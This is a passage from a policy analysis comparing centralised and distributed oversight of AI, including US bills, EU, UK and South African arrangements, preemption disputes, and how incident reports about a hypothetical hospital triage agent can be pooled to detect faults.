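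### An expert agency or an industry body

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency because, they argue, the United States has built up "regulatory debt" by stretching laws written for other purposes to cover new technology. Their argument has little to do with superintelligence. The Privacy Act of 1974 binds only federal agencies. In 1988, after a reporter obtained a Supreme Court nominee's video rental records, Congress passed a narrow law protecting such records. Such laws leave gaps between them, and AI companies now operate in many of those gaps.

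Their agency would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. This range could matter for the triage agent. If the vendor used patients' messages to train other products, or bought its only rival, a department devoted to dangerous capabilities might have no reason to act, while this agency would. But it would need specialists in medicine, insurance, competition and data protection as well as AI. The argument from regulatory debt is persuasive about the need for better laws but less so about the need for one agency, because Congress could also close many of the gaps by giving existing regulators new powers.

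Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities brokers. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake. Google outlined a similar body in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026). It would be an independent organisation with industry backing and federal oversight, and it would set safety standards for the most advanced models and verify voluntary audits. For widely used applications, Google proposes adapting existing laws instead.

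The triage agent is an application, so under Google's plan its hospitals and insurers would keep their present regulators, and the new body would oversee at most the underlying model. This division makes some sense, because engineers from the leading companies know how to test a frontier model, and an industry body could revise a technical standard faster than Congress can amend a law. But no single body would be able to connect a change in the model with an overloaded clinic.

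Ramzanali and Lenhart mainly object that FINRA doesn't regulate alone. It enforces federal securities law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees and approves its work. They also cite the campaign group Better Markets, which found "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support. Google's outline includes federal oversight, so comparing it with an unsupervised FINRA is a little unfair. Its bigger weakness is that the audits are voluntary. A developer with something to hide could decline an audit, and customers would have to work out what the refusal meant.

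The Trump administration has so far relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 order created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Trump later announced plans for an AI Force and an AI "czar" to lead federal policy. In September, the Associated Press reported that six companies had signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force. The AI Force, since renamed the Super Intelligence Force, may centralise policy within the government, but requiring every developer to seek approval would take a law. The executive does have some less precise powers, such as export controls, which the Commerce Department used in June to make Anthropic suspend its newest models.

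| Proposal | What the central body would do | What a developer must do | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | Set safety rules, issue charters and approve systems above the training threshold | Submit plans, then get approval before release | Prison for individuals; "corporate death penalty" for companies |
| S. 2938 | Evaluate advanced systems in the Energy Department | Comply with the programme before deployment | Fine of at least $1 million a day |
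| Ramzanali and Lenhart | Enforce federal rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data | Follow those rules | Enforcement by the agency |
| Google's standards body | Set standards for frontier models and verify audits | Nothing compulsory, because audits are voluntary | No penalty in Google's outline |
| White House accord | Little, because companies run their own controls | Keep its promises on controls and auditing | No legal penalty |

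### Europe's partial centralisation

The EU has one central office supervise some AI systems and leaves the rest to national authorities. The original AI Act allowed the European Commission's AI Office to supervise a system if the same company had developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the Office the only supervisor of such systems, and of AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities would still supervise AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, as well as systems that one company builds on another company's model. The resulting amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, although many of the duties on high-risk systems start only in December 2027 or later.

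Drawing the line at the developer has a practical basis. The AI Office already supervises general-purpose models, and a company that makes both the model and the product holds the records for both, so a single supervisor can trace a fault from one to the other without asking 27 countries for help. When different companies make the model and the product, the records are split anyway, and a national authority is closer to the customers. National authorities and testing bodies also already have working procedures for products such as medical devices.

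Under the Commission's proposal, the triage agent could have several supervisors. If the vendor built its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the parts that check insurance claims and sort benefit applications. Software that ranks patients by urgency will often count as a medical device, so national authorities would still supervise that part. If the vendor then replaced its own model with one bought from another company, national authorities would take over the claims and benefits parts too, even though the hospitals and insurers might notice no difference. This division depends on who supplies the model. Supervisors can check that from contracts, but it doesn't determine how the agent affects patients and claimants.

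Poland's plan would centralise control within one country. In October 2024 its digital ministry published a draft law to create a single new commission that would supervise AI across sectors, instead of dividing the work among existing regulators. The commission could compare what the agent does in Polish hospitals with what it does at Polish insurers, but it could not see what the same agent does in Germany. The AI Office covers all the member states, but only for certain systems. In the United Kingdom, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September 2026 for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A rights-based approach could cover someone whose sickness support the agent wrongly flagged, whether or not the underlying model is powerful enough to count as frontier AI. A UK regulator would still have to deal with vendors and models from other countries.

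### One international body

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of international organisations to assess whether a single global body should govern AI. They drew their cases mainly from trade, the environment and arms control, and chose them to illustrate particular advantages and dangers. The cases therefore show what can happen to such a body but not how often it does.

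Their first argument for centralising is that it creates political power. The World Trade Organization (WTO) became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental governance has no comparable centre, and its treaties have sometimes worked against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons. These spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. The overloaded clinics in the invented example are a similar case.

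Centralising oversight can also make it cheaper to take part. Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements each require their own meetings and reports, which poorer countries and civil society groups struggle to afford. Separate AI bodies likewise have to compete for the same few machine learning specialists.

The first argument against comprehensive central control is that international agreements take a long time to negotiate. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. Cihon and colleagues expect AI negotiations to be especially difficult because a few states have much more at stake than the others, and because companies often know more than governments. The tariff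 comparison isn't exact, since the later round covered harder subjects as well as more countries, but AI is changing quickly, so negotiators have less time to reach agreement.

A central body can also be brittle. Cihon and colleagues use the term to mean that it may collapse, or be captured by those it regulates, because it cannot adapt. The International Labour Organization, for example, had great difficulty reforming its procedures in the 1990s. If a prominent AI organisation failed in public, governments might refuse to support a better one later. If it survived but achieved little, it could still obstruct a better one. A collection of smaller bodies would fail as badly only if they all failed together.

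Strict rules also tend to keep powerful countries out. Negotiators weakened the legal obligations in the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without Senate approval. The countries that lead AI development may be the least willing to accept tight limits, so a global body may have to either weaken its rules or proceed without those countries.

Some of the history supports both sides. Where several bodies cover a subject, governments and campaigners can choose whichever one suits them. Campaigners against landmines did this when talks in one forum stalled, and obtained the Ottawa Treaty. Developed countries also moved rules on intellectual property to forums they preferred, despite protests from developing ones. Separate arrangements can also grow together, as scattered trade agreements eventually did in the WTO, but this took decades. Cihon and colleagues conclude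 that a well-designed body with a manageable set of issues could help, and that a bad one might be worse than none. They recommend first watching whether existing bodies contradict each other, coordinate and fill gaps, and then deciding whether to centralise. That was reasonable advice in 2020, though waiting is worse if harm accumulates in the meantime.

### How the arguments apply to the triage agent

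Pooled expertise is the most convincing reason to centralise the testing of the agent. One laboratory needs about 3,000 emergency cases to check the error limit. If each of the 200 hospitals ran the same check separately, they would need 600,000 cases and 200 teams who knew how to design the test. A small hospital might take years to collect its 3,000. The laboratory can do this testing without deciding how each hospital should use the agent afterwards.

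Uniform rules help most where people need to compare or combine information. If every hospital reports a misranked emergency in the same form, a regulator can add the reports together. The vendor also benefits, because it can build one product instead of adjusting it to 200 contracts. Uniform settings are harder to defend. A single national ratio of missed emergencies to needless referrals treats a needless referral as the same burden for every patient, but it may take an afternoon for someone who lives beside a heart clinic and two days and a hotel stay for someone who lives three hours away.

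A regulator also has far more bargaining power than any one hospital. If a hospital refuses to buy the agent, the vendor loses one of its 200 hospital customers, or 0.5%, whereas a regulator can close the whole market. This power is greatest before deployment. Once hospitals have reorganised their work around the agent, withdrawing it could harm their patients, and the vendor knows this. Anyone who values central bargaining power therefore has a reason to prefer advance approval to a power of withdrawal alone. In a small country, the regulator's threat may be weak even before deployment, because the vendor could decide that the market isn't worth the trouble.

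Requiring approval in advance delays good updates as well as bad ones. Suppose an approved version of the agent misranks one patient a week at each hospital, and the vendor writes a correction in a day. If the regulator takes 30 days to review the correction, the agent will misrank about 860 more patients in that time. The regulator could reduce this harm by letting the vendor return to an earlier approved version without a new review, which works if the earlier version doesn't have the same fault. But if the regulator waived review for anything the vendor called a correction, the vendor could easily get around the rule.

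A mistake in the central test would reach all 200 hospitals, but a regulator can limit this weakness. Cihon and colleagues suggest periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless somebody renews it. If the error limit expired every two years, the regulator would have to recheck whether "emergency" still meant what it did when the test was designed. The drawback is that the vendor and the hospitals would be less certain about future rules.

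Poor fit is harder for a central regulator to fix. The regulator could let hospitals apply for exceptions, and so learn about the hospital with many interpreted conversations or the one three hours from a clinic. If each of the 200 hospitals applied four times a year, and each application took a reviewer two days, the work would take 1,600 working days a year, or between seven and eight full-time reviewers. A national regulator could staff this for one product. If it oversaw 1,000 products as widely used as this one, it would need more than 7,000 reviewers for exceptions alone, and they would be judging the circumstances of hospitals they had probably never visited.

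## Oversight shared among many bodies

Hospital inspectors, insurance supervisors and data-protection officials already know much of what those 7,000 reviewers would have to learn. Distributed control leaves each of them in charge of their own field, so no central body has to rebuild that expertise. But the vendor of the triage agent may then receive contradictory orders from two regulators, or no order at all because each thinks a fault is the other's responsibility.

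### Mutual adjustment

In *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965), Lindblom described several forms of mutual adjustment. In the simplest, a body takes the others' decisions as given and adapts its own. It may also choose a rule to avoid damaging another body's work. Or it may try to change what other bodies do by bargaining, returning a favour, or deciding first so that they have to work around its decision.

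Suppose the health regulator requires a nurse to confirm every ranking the agent makes. An insurance regulator that knows this can tell insurers to accept the nurse's note as evidence for a claim instead of demanding a second review. If the note lacks a detail that insurers need, the two regulators can bargain over the form without agreeing on how much patient safety is worth in higher premiums. Each regulator acts as what Lindblom calls a watchdog, one for patient safety and the other for affordable premiums.

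Whether the adjustments settle down depends on how strongly each body reacts. Suppose each of the five groups of institutions, which together send 50 patients a day to clinics with room for 30, has its own regulator. Every regulator can see the excess of 20, but none can give orders to another. If each cuts its group's referrals by a fifth of the excess, or four patients, the total falls to 30 the next day. If each cuts by half the excess, all five groups drop from ten patients to none, and the clinics are empty. The regulators then see 30 free places, each adds 15 patients, and 75 arrive.

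In general, if n bodies each correct a share k of an excess E, the excess in the next round is (1 − nk)E. It shrinks only if k is below 2/n, which is 0.4 for five regulators and 0.01 for 200 hospitals acting separately. The regulators can keep to this limit without a superior body, but they need a shared figure for the excess and a rough idea of how many others are reacting to it. In the invented case they have neither.

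### The conditions for polycentric governance

In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961), Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren argued that dozens of separate local governments in one American city region can work as a system, although reformers thought the result must be chaos. They do so to the extent that they take each other into account when they compete, make contracts with each other, and have some central mechanism for settling conflicts. Polycentric governance can therefore include a central body such as a court or a legislature.

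They also proposed that each unit's boundaries should include the people its decisions affect. This is hard to achieve with the triage agent, because the right unit might be a region for crowded clinics, a hospital for staffing, and every user of the product for a faulty update.

Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues examined part of this theory in studies of American police forces during the 1970s. They found that small and medium-sized forces generally did at least as well as large ones at patrolling and answering calls, while crime laboratories benefited from serving a wider area. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) compared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users managed themselves. The systems that lasted had clear boundaries, rules that suited local conditions and that users could help change, monitors who answered to the users, penalties that rose with repeated offences,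 and inexpensive ways to settle disputes. Outside authorities let the users make their own rules, and larger systems had several layers of organisation.

These conditions don't arise by themselves among AI regulators. A farmer can often see whether a neighbour has taken too much water, but an insurance supervisor can't see a hospital's referrals. A farmer also has to keep living beside the neighbours, whereas a software vendor can leave a small market. The Ostroms' research shows that people can govern well without a single authority, but most of their evidence comes from services and resources that the people involved could observe.

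Decker, in *Artificial intelligence governance in the European Union*, applies the idea to the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together representatives of the member states. He argues that the Board could make EU regulation more responsive and help innovation, though his mapping of the bodies involved is preliminary. He defines the idea as independent centres of decision coming together to create common policy. The 1961 article required less, since regulators can adjust to each other's decisions without ever agreeing on a common policy.

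### Four regulators and one agent

Suppose all the triage agent's customers are in one country, which has separate regulators for health, insurance, data protection and equality. The table shows which of them would probably have a duty to act on each of four faults, if their powers resembled those of British regulators.

| Fault | Health | Insurance | Data protection | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
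| The agent ranks patients who speak through interpreters too low | Yes, for patient safety | No | Yes, if it uses personal data inaccurately or unfairly | Yes, if the pattern amounts to discrimination |
| Insurers' copies refuse valid claims from hospitals that write them plainly | No | Perhaps, if its duties extend to hospitals as well as policyholders | Only for the personal data in the claims | Only if a protected group fares worse |
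| The benefits agency's copy flags sound applications | No | No | Yes, for the use of applicants' data | Yes, if disabled people, for instance, fare worse |
| Hospitals together send 400 extra patients a day to the clinics | Only if it can act across hospitals | No | No | No |

Three regulators have a duty over the interpreted conversations. Any of them might notice the problem, but the vendor has to answer three investigations, and the regulators' demands may conflict. A data-protection regulator may want hospitals to keep less information about each patient, while an equality regulator needs to know who used an interpreter in order to compare the two groups. William Malcolm of the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that collecting less data can sometimes create more bias.

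The benefits agency has no sector regulator in the table, so an applicant has to rely on data-protection and equality law. If the agent flags valid applications from all groups equally, the equality regulator has little reason to act. The overloaded clinics are in an even worse position, because no copy of the agent has mishandled personal data or discriminated against anyone, so all four regulators could do their jobs well and the clinics would still be overloaded.

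### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

The UK has no single AI regulator. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI. In January 2026, ministers asked 19 regulators to publish plans for handling it, according to AI Central's newsletter article *Passing The Buck*. A transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026) records evidence from three of these regulators: the ICO, the communications regulator Ofcom, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC).

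Each regulator's powers depend on the laws that created it. The ICO can act anywhere in the economy, but only on personal data. Ofcom can act on AI in the sectors Parliament has assigned to it, and its witness, Andrew Breeze, said some chatbots and image generators don't fall clearly within its online safety duties. The EHRC enforces the Equality Act against employers and service providers, while the Human Rights Act binds only public bodies. In the invented case, a patient could therefore rely on the Human Rights Act against the benefits agency but not against a private insurer.

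Neither the EHRC nor the ICO can reject an AI product before its release, and Computer Weekly reports the same of Ofcom. Organisations must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of data, but Malcolm said it has "no veto as such". A new law will let the ICO demand technical reports and compel witnesses. These powers will help it find out what went wrong and may deter carelessness, but patients would still be the first to encounter any fault the vendor missed.

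Resources vary widely between regulators. Ofcom told the committee it employs about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. The EHRC's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, called a 35% cut over ten years. She said the EHRC has strong powers to examine the data behind a system with discriminatory outcomes, and that capacity is a bigger problem for it than powers. The government had promised to discuss future needs with regulators before its spending review, but Stephenson said it had not done so with the EHRC.

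She also gave an example similar to the hypothetical benefits agency. The tax authority used AI to look for people who had claimed child benefit after leaving the country, but in 63% of cases the people identified had not left permanently. Some had flown out and come back over the land border from Ireland, and the data did not show their return. Stephenson considered healthcare well regulated and social security much less so, and thought areas like social security might need additional rules.

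The main formal channel between digital regulators is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), formed in 2020. Its members are Ofcom, the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. They share knowledge and jointly answer some questions from companies. Ofcom and the ICO also share an office and were working together on Grok, the AI system on the social network X. The EHRC is not a member, but it worked with the DRCF on one fairness project.

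Breeze thought four members was about right, because "you add more people in, and it tends to get harder to co-ordinate". The number of pairs rises quickly with membership, from six among four regulators to 78 among 13 and 171 among 19, so a large system can't rely on bilateral conversations for long. But a small forum leaves out some relevant regulators. Of those responsible for the triage agent, the data protection and insurers' conduct regulators would be members, while the health and equality regulators could take part only if invited.

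The witnesses did not reject a central body outright. Breeze wanted any coordinating body to delegate to Ofcom where Ofcom had the expertise, and Stephenson wanted the government to fund existing regulators first. Both answers suit the witnesses' own organisations, but they are reasonable because a new body would need the same specialists. Neither answer covers who would be responsible for the clinics. The committee has since called for a single regulator.

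### South Africa's draft policy

South Africa's draft national AI policy, on which the government invited comments in the spring of 2026, proposed that existing authorities govern AI in their own sectors instead of creating a single AI regulator. An AI Office would help coordinate these authorities.

*The CIO's case for South Africa's AI governance model* (Maetsa, 2026) defends shared oversight with industrial examples. Software that controls combustion in a power plant already comes under an energy regulator, the environment department's air-quality rules and workplace safety law. Mine inspectors know that an underground earthquake monitor that fails silently is far more dangerous than a shopping website that recommends the wrong product. Maetsa argues that a central AI regulator could not know every industry this well and would take years to build.

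Maetsa admits that sector regulators may develop conflicting standards, and that much will depend on how well the AI Office works. He is a technology manager at Sasol, an energy and chemicals company that several of these authorities regulate. He also tells his fellow executives that companies which engage early will have "disproportionate influence" over what responsible AI means in their industries. That influence appeals to companies but gives everyone else a reason to worry about leaving the details to each sector. Parliament had meanwhile questioned whether the government could finish the policy in 2026/27 as planned.

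### Private auditors with public licences

Public bodies can also share oversight with private ones. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments should license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. Governments would set the required outcomes, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper or better ways of achieving them. A regulator whose clients failed to meet those outcomes would lose its licence.

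The government might require the triage agent to rank no more than one emergency in 1,000 as routine. One private regulator might test each update on old patient records, while another might place staff in a sample of hospitals. The vendor would choose between them, and the government wouldn't have to know in advance which method was better. This partly answers Hayek's objection to central planning. But the government would still need an independent count of misranked emergencies. Without one, private regulators could compete by being lenient, and the government would have no grounds for withdrawing a licence.

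SB 813, a California bill of 2025, adopted part of this idea. The version that legislators considered that spring would have the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would give a developer a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The more modest AB 1405, from the same session, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct by them. A register like this mostly helps people identify an auditor and find out where to complain, and it gives less assurance of the auditor's competence than a licence would.

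The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026, would create a fuller licensing scheme. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license "independent verification organizations". Developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would each have to retain one. The organisation could see unredacted records at any time, and would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

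The verifiers would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk far enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Private verifiers would therefore decide how much benefit justifies a chance of mass casualties, and they may not be independent of the clients that pay them. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, has said that lawmakers should first define what an AI audit measures. He has a commercial interest in that definition, but he is right that without one, two competent auditors could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

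### Who gives way when regulators disagree

Members of a forum such as the DRCF can learn from each other and often avoid conflicts, but none of them has to yield to the others. If two members give the triage agent's vendor incompatible orders, the forum can't decide which order the vendor should follow.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) settles such conflicts through a lead authority. Under its "one-stop shop", a company that operates in several member states deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its main establishment. That regulator investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, which normally have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, makes a binding decision.

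Ireland's regulator leads on many large technology companies, including WhatsApp, because their European headquarters are there. It opened an inquiry into WhatsApp in December 2018 and circulated its draft decision two years later, proposing a fine of €30–50 million. Eight other authorities objected, and after the Board's decision in 2021 the fine was €225 million. The objections made a large difference, so the lead authority did not decide for everyone. But the case took almost three years, and a vendor that updates its AI product every month would release more than 30 versions in that time.

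The EU has since adopted a regulation to speed up cross-border cases. From April 2027, a lead authority will normally have 15 months to submit a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases. It will also have to send the other authorities an early summary of the main issues, which should reveal disagreements sooner. The regulation doesn't provide more investigators for small countries where many companies have their headquarters.

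Under mutual recognition, regulators accept each other's approvals. In the *Cassis de Dijon* case of 1979, the EU's Court of Justice held that Germany could not keep out a French liqueur merely because it had less alcohol than German rules required. A product lawfully on sale in one member state could be sold in the others, unless a country had a strong enough reason to refuse it. If health regulators applied this to the triage agent, a test in France would also count in Germany. The vendor would avoid a second test of some 3,000 emergencies, but regulators would miss faults that appear only with German patients or hospitals.

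Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, recommend deliberate overlap and consistency between countries' rules. They expect this to make trade easier and to discourage companies from seeking out the most convenient regulator. Google's charitable arm paid for the work, and large companies would save money if countries followed the recommendation. Consistency also matters to the public, because if countries accepted each other's approvals without it, vendors would benefit from seeking approval in the least demanding country.

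In a federal system, the national legislature can decide how far its laws override local rules. Suppose a federal law required vendors to report serious incidents within 30 days, while one state allowed ten days and another 60. As a floor, the federal law would replace the 60-day rule but keep the stricter ten-day rule, while as a ceiling it would replace both.

| Device | Who gives way | What it offers | Where it fails |
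|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Nobody has to | Shared knowledge at low cost | Serious disagreements can persist |
| Lead authority | Other regulators, though they can object | One main regulator for each company | Cases pile up where companies have their headquarters |
| Mutual recognition | The country where people use the product | One approval for several markets | Vendors may seek the least demanding approver |
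| Federal floor | States with weaker rules | A minimum everywhere, with room for stricter rules | Stricter states may still differ from each other |
| Federal ceiling | All states with rules on the subject | One set of duties | States can't make up for a weak federal rule |

### The American dispute over preemption

In the United States, the main dispute over who should regulate AI is now about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to restrain the states without new legislation by signing Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, which directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband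 Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

An executive order can direct federal lawyers and attach conditions to some federal money, but it can't repeal a state's law. Alan Butler, who heads the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this argument within days of the order. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that state AI laws give way where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The courts have not tested the administration's theory against Colorado's AI law, because the state rewrote the law before any ruling.

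Federal political pressure can stop a state AI bill without a court ruling. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed HB 286, which would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

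Congress took up the question again in June 2026, when Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws on how companies build AI models for three years, unless Congress renewed the suspension, but left states free to regulate how people use AI. The suspended laws would have included a California requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the suspension.

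The two representatives split the draft into separate bills, and the FRONTIER Act contains the safety rules. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws at issue.

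The bill would still leave the states some power. State attorneys general could choose to receive developers' reports and could seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, so many officials could enforce the federal rules. States could also keep their general laws, protections for children, and rules for the organisations that use AI, so a state could require a nurse to check the triage agent's rankings. It is less certain that the state could demand incident reports from the vendor. Misranked patients are not a "catastrophic risk" as the bill defines it, but if courts interpreted the ban broadly, a vendor could argue that the state cannot regulate its product.

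On 19 November, after the Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan's office released a summary of a new version that would replace the ban with a federal minimum, leaving more protective state laws in force. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build new models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may proceed without him. By the end of November, her office had not released the full text.

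#### The case for state experiment

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", in which legislators can try different approaches and give Congress examples to copy. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December debate in which he accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He wanted states to keep authority over fraud, deepfakes and children's online safety, and he objected to even a three-year freeze because the technology changes so quickly.

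Experience in one state can help another. Members of North Carolina's AI council looked to other states for ideas, a simple form of mutual adjustment. But legislators learn little from an experiment if nobody measures the result. If Illinois required audits and Utah didn't, comparing them would require both states to count incidents the same way. Many incidents would also affect both states at once, since the same companies sell the same models everywhere. Legislators can learn more from state rules on how organisations use AI, because a rule for hospitals can change practice in one state without changing it elsewhere.

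#### The case from compliance cost

Schruers argues for one national standard. At the same debate, he said that states may define AI products differently, and pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Faveri and colleagues cite a similar finding by the Center for Democracy and Technology that orders issued by state governors define AI inconsistently.

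Schruers is especially concerned about small companies. If complying with each state's law cost $40,000 a year regardless of a company's size, complying with all 50 would cost $2 million a year. That is 20% of revenue for a company that earns $10 million, but 0.02% for one that earns $10 billion. This argument is much weaker for the FRONTIER Act, because its audit duty applies only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and they can afford to comply with 50 laws.

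CCIA's chief economist has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate rests on the industry association's own assumptions, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, not lower compliance costs. He also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The number of laws is a better measure of what companies must obey, though it doesn't show how many apply to any one company.

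#### What a floor would leave unsettled

A company can often satisfy several different laws by following the strictest. If one state wants incident reports within 10 days and another within 15, a vendor that always reports within 10 complies with both. This doesn't work when one law requires a vendor to keep a record that another requires it to delete. Butler thinks Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave direct conflicts between state and federal rules to the courts. That would not resolve conflicts between two strict state laws.

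A floor also requires someone to decide which laws are "more protective". Suppose the federal law required a yearly audit of the largest developers, while a state required one every two years from every developer whose products hospitals use. The state's law would cover more companies but require fewer audits of each. A court could compare the laws provision by provision, keeping the state's wider coverage and replacing its slower timetable, or it could judge each law as a whole and perhaps strike down the state's. Congress could instead give the decision to the new Under Secretary, which would put a federal official in charge of how much authority the states keep.

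None of the three speakers at the December debate was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. The FRONTIER Act and the Sanders and Casar bill will both lapse in January 2027 unless they pass first. Fiefia, who won a seat in the Utah Senate in November, plans to bring back his bill in the state's next session.

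## Pooling partial views of a deployed system

Many of the laws and bills in the preemption dispute require developers to report incidents, but reporting is only one of the steps needed to correct a system. When the triage agent ranks a patient too low, someone has to notice the harm, connect it to the agent and report it. Someone then has to combine the report with others, work out what they have in common and send the finding back to the hospitals, so that it reaches somebody who can correct the agent.

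### What each step loses

A missed emergency often looks like bad luck. The patient may collapse a week later and go to a different hospital, where the doctors never see the system's ranking that delayed treatment. Even a hospital with the full record has to work out whether a nurse would have ranked the patient higher.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, describe a case of this difficulty. In January 2019 a patient had a negative result from a heart analysis by the company HeartFlow, then developed serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. HeartFlow reported an injury, but its investigation found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake.

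Other problems are never reported. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage tool so unhelpful that doctors ignore it. The doctors have no malfunction to report, so the manufacturer and the regulator don't learn that the tool is useless.

The reports that do arrive may use different definitions of an emergency, and two reports may describe the same patient. An analyst also needs to know how many patients the agent ranked, because ten errors in 1,000 cases and ten in a million call for different responses.

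A correct finding can still fail to reach someone who will act on it. *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) describes a global bank whose fraud-detection software made sound predictions. Staff sent some alerts to the wrong team, duplicated others, and left some unresolved because no group clearly owned the next step. The bank dealt with this by going through the process step by step and assigning each decision to a particular team. That is harder across 200 hospitals because they have no common manager to assign the decisions.

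### What the pool can detect

Suppose an update gives the triage agent a fault that harms one patient in 10,000, and each of the 200 hospitals handles 500 cases a month. One hospital should expect 0.05 harms a month, or one every 20 months. Together the hospitals handle 100,000 cases a month and should expect ten harms. If the harms occur independently, a given hospital has a 12% chance of seeing two or more in a year, so most hospitals would not have two cases to compare. The chance that the pooled records would include no harms from the first month is about one in 22,000.

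These figures assume that every harm leads to a report. Suppose instead that staff notice half the harms, connect a fifth of those to the agent, and report half of the ones they connect. The pool then receives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5% of the harms, or one report every two months. An analyst who starts investigating at the third report will start after about nine days on average with full reporting, and after six months with 5% reporting. The fault will have harmed about 60 people by the time she starts with 5% reporting, compared with three with full reporting.

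By the same multiplication, if staff reported every harm they had connected to the agent, the share would rise from 5% to 10%. If they instead connected four-fifths of the harms they noticed, up from one-fifth, it would rise to 20%. Putting the agent's ranking in the patient's record, where the next doctor will see it, might therefore do more than increasing the penalty for failing to report.

The analyst's job is harder if similar harms also occur without the fault. Let *b* be the usual number of such harms a month, *f* the number the fault adds, and *r* the share that people report. After *T* months the fault has added *rfT* reports, while chance typically moves the usual count up or down by about √(*rbT*). If the analyst waits until the excess is twice as large as that, she has to wait

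*T* = 4*b* / (*rf*²) months.

If 20 harms a month are usual and the fault adds ten more, she waits 0.8 months when everyone reports and 16 months when 5% do. Over those 16 months, the fault harms 160 people.

A change in reporting habits can also look like a fault. If a news story raised the reporting share from 5% to 7.5%, the pool would receive 1.5 reports a month instead of one, the same increase that the fault causes. To tell the two apart, the analyst needs evidence that doesn't depend on anyone suspecting an error, such as the number of patients who return as emergencies within a week of being ranked low.

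### The FDA's reports on medical AI

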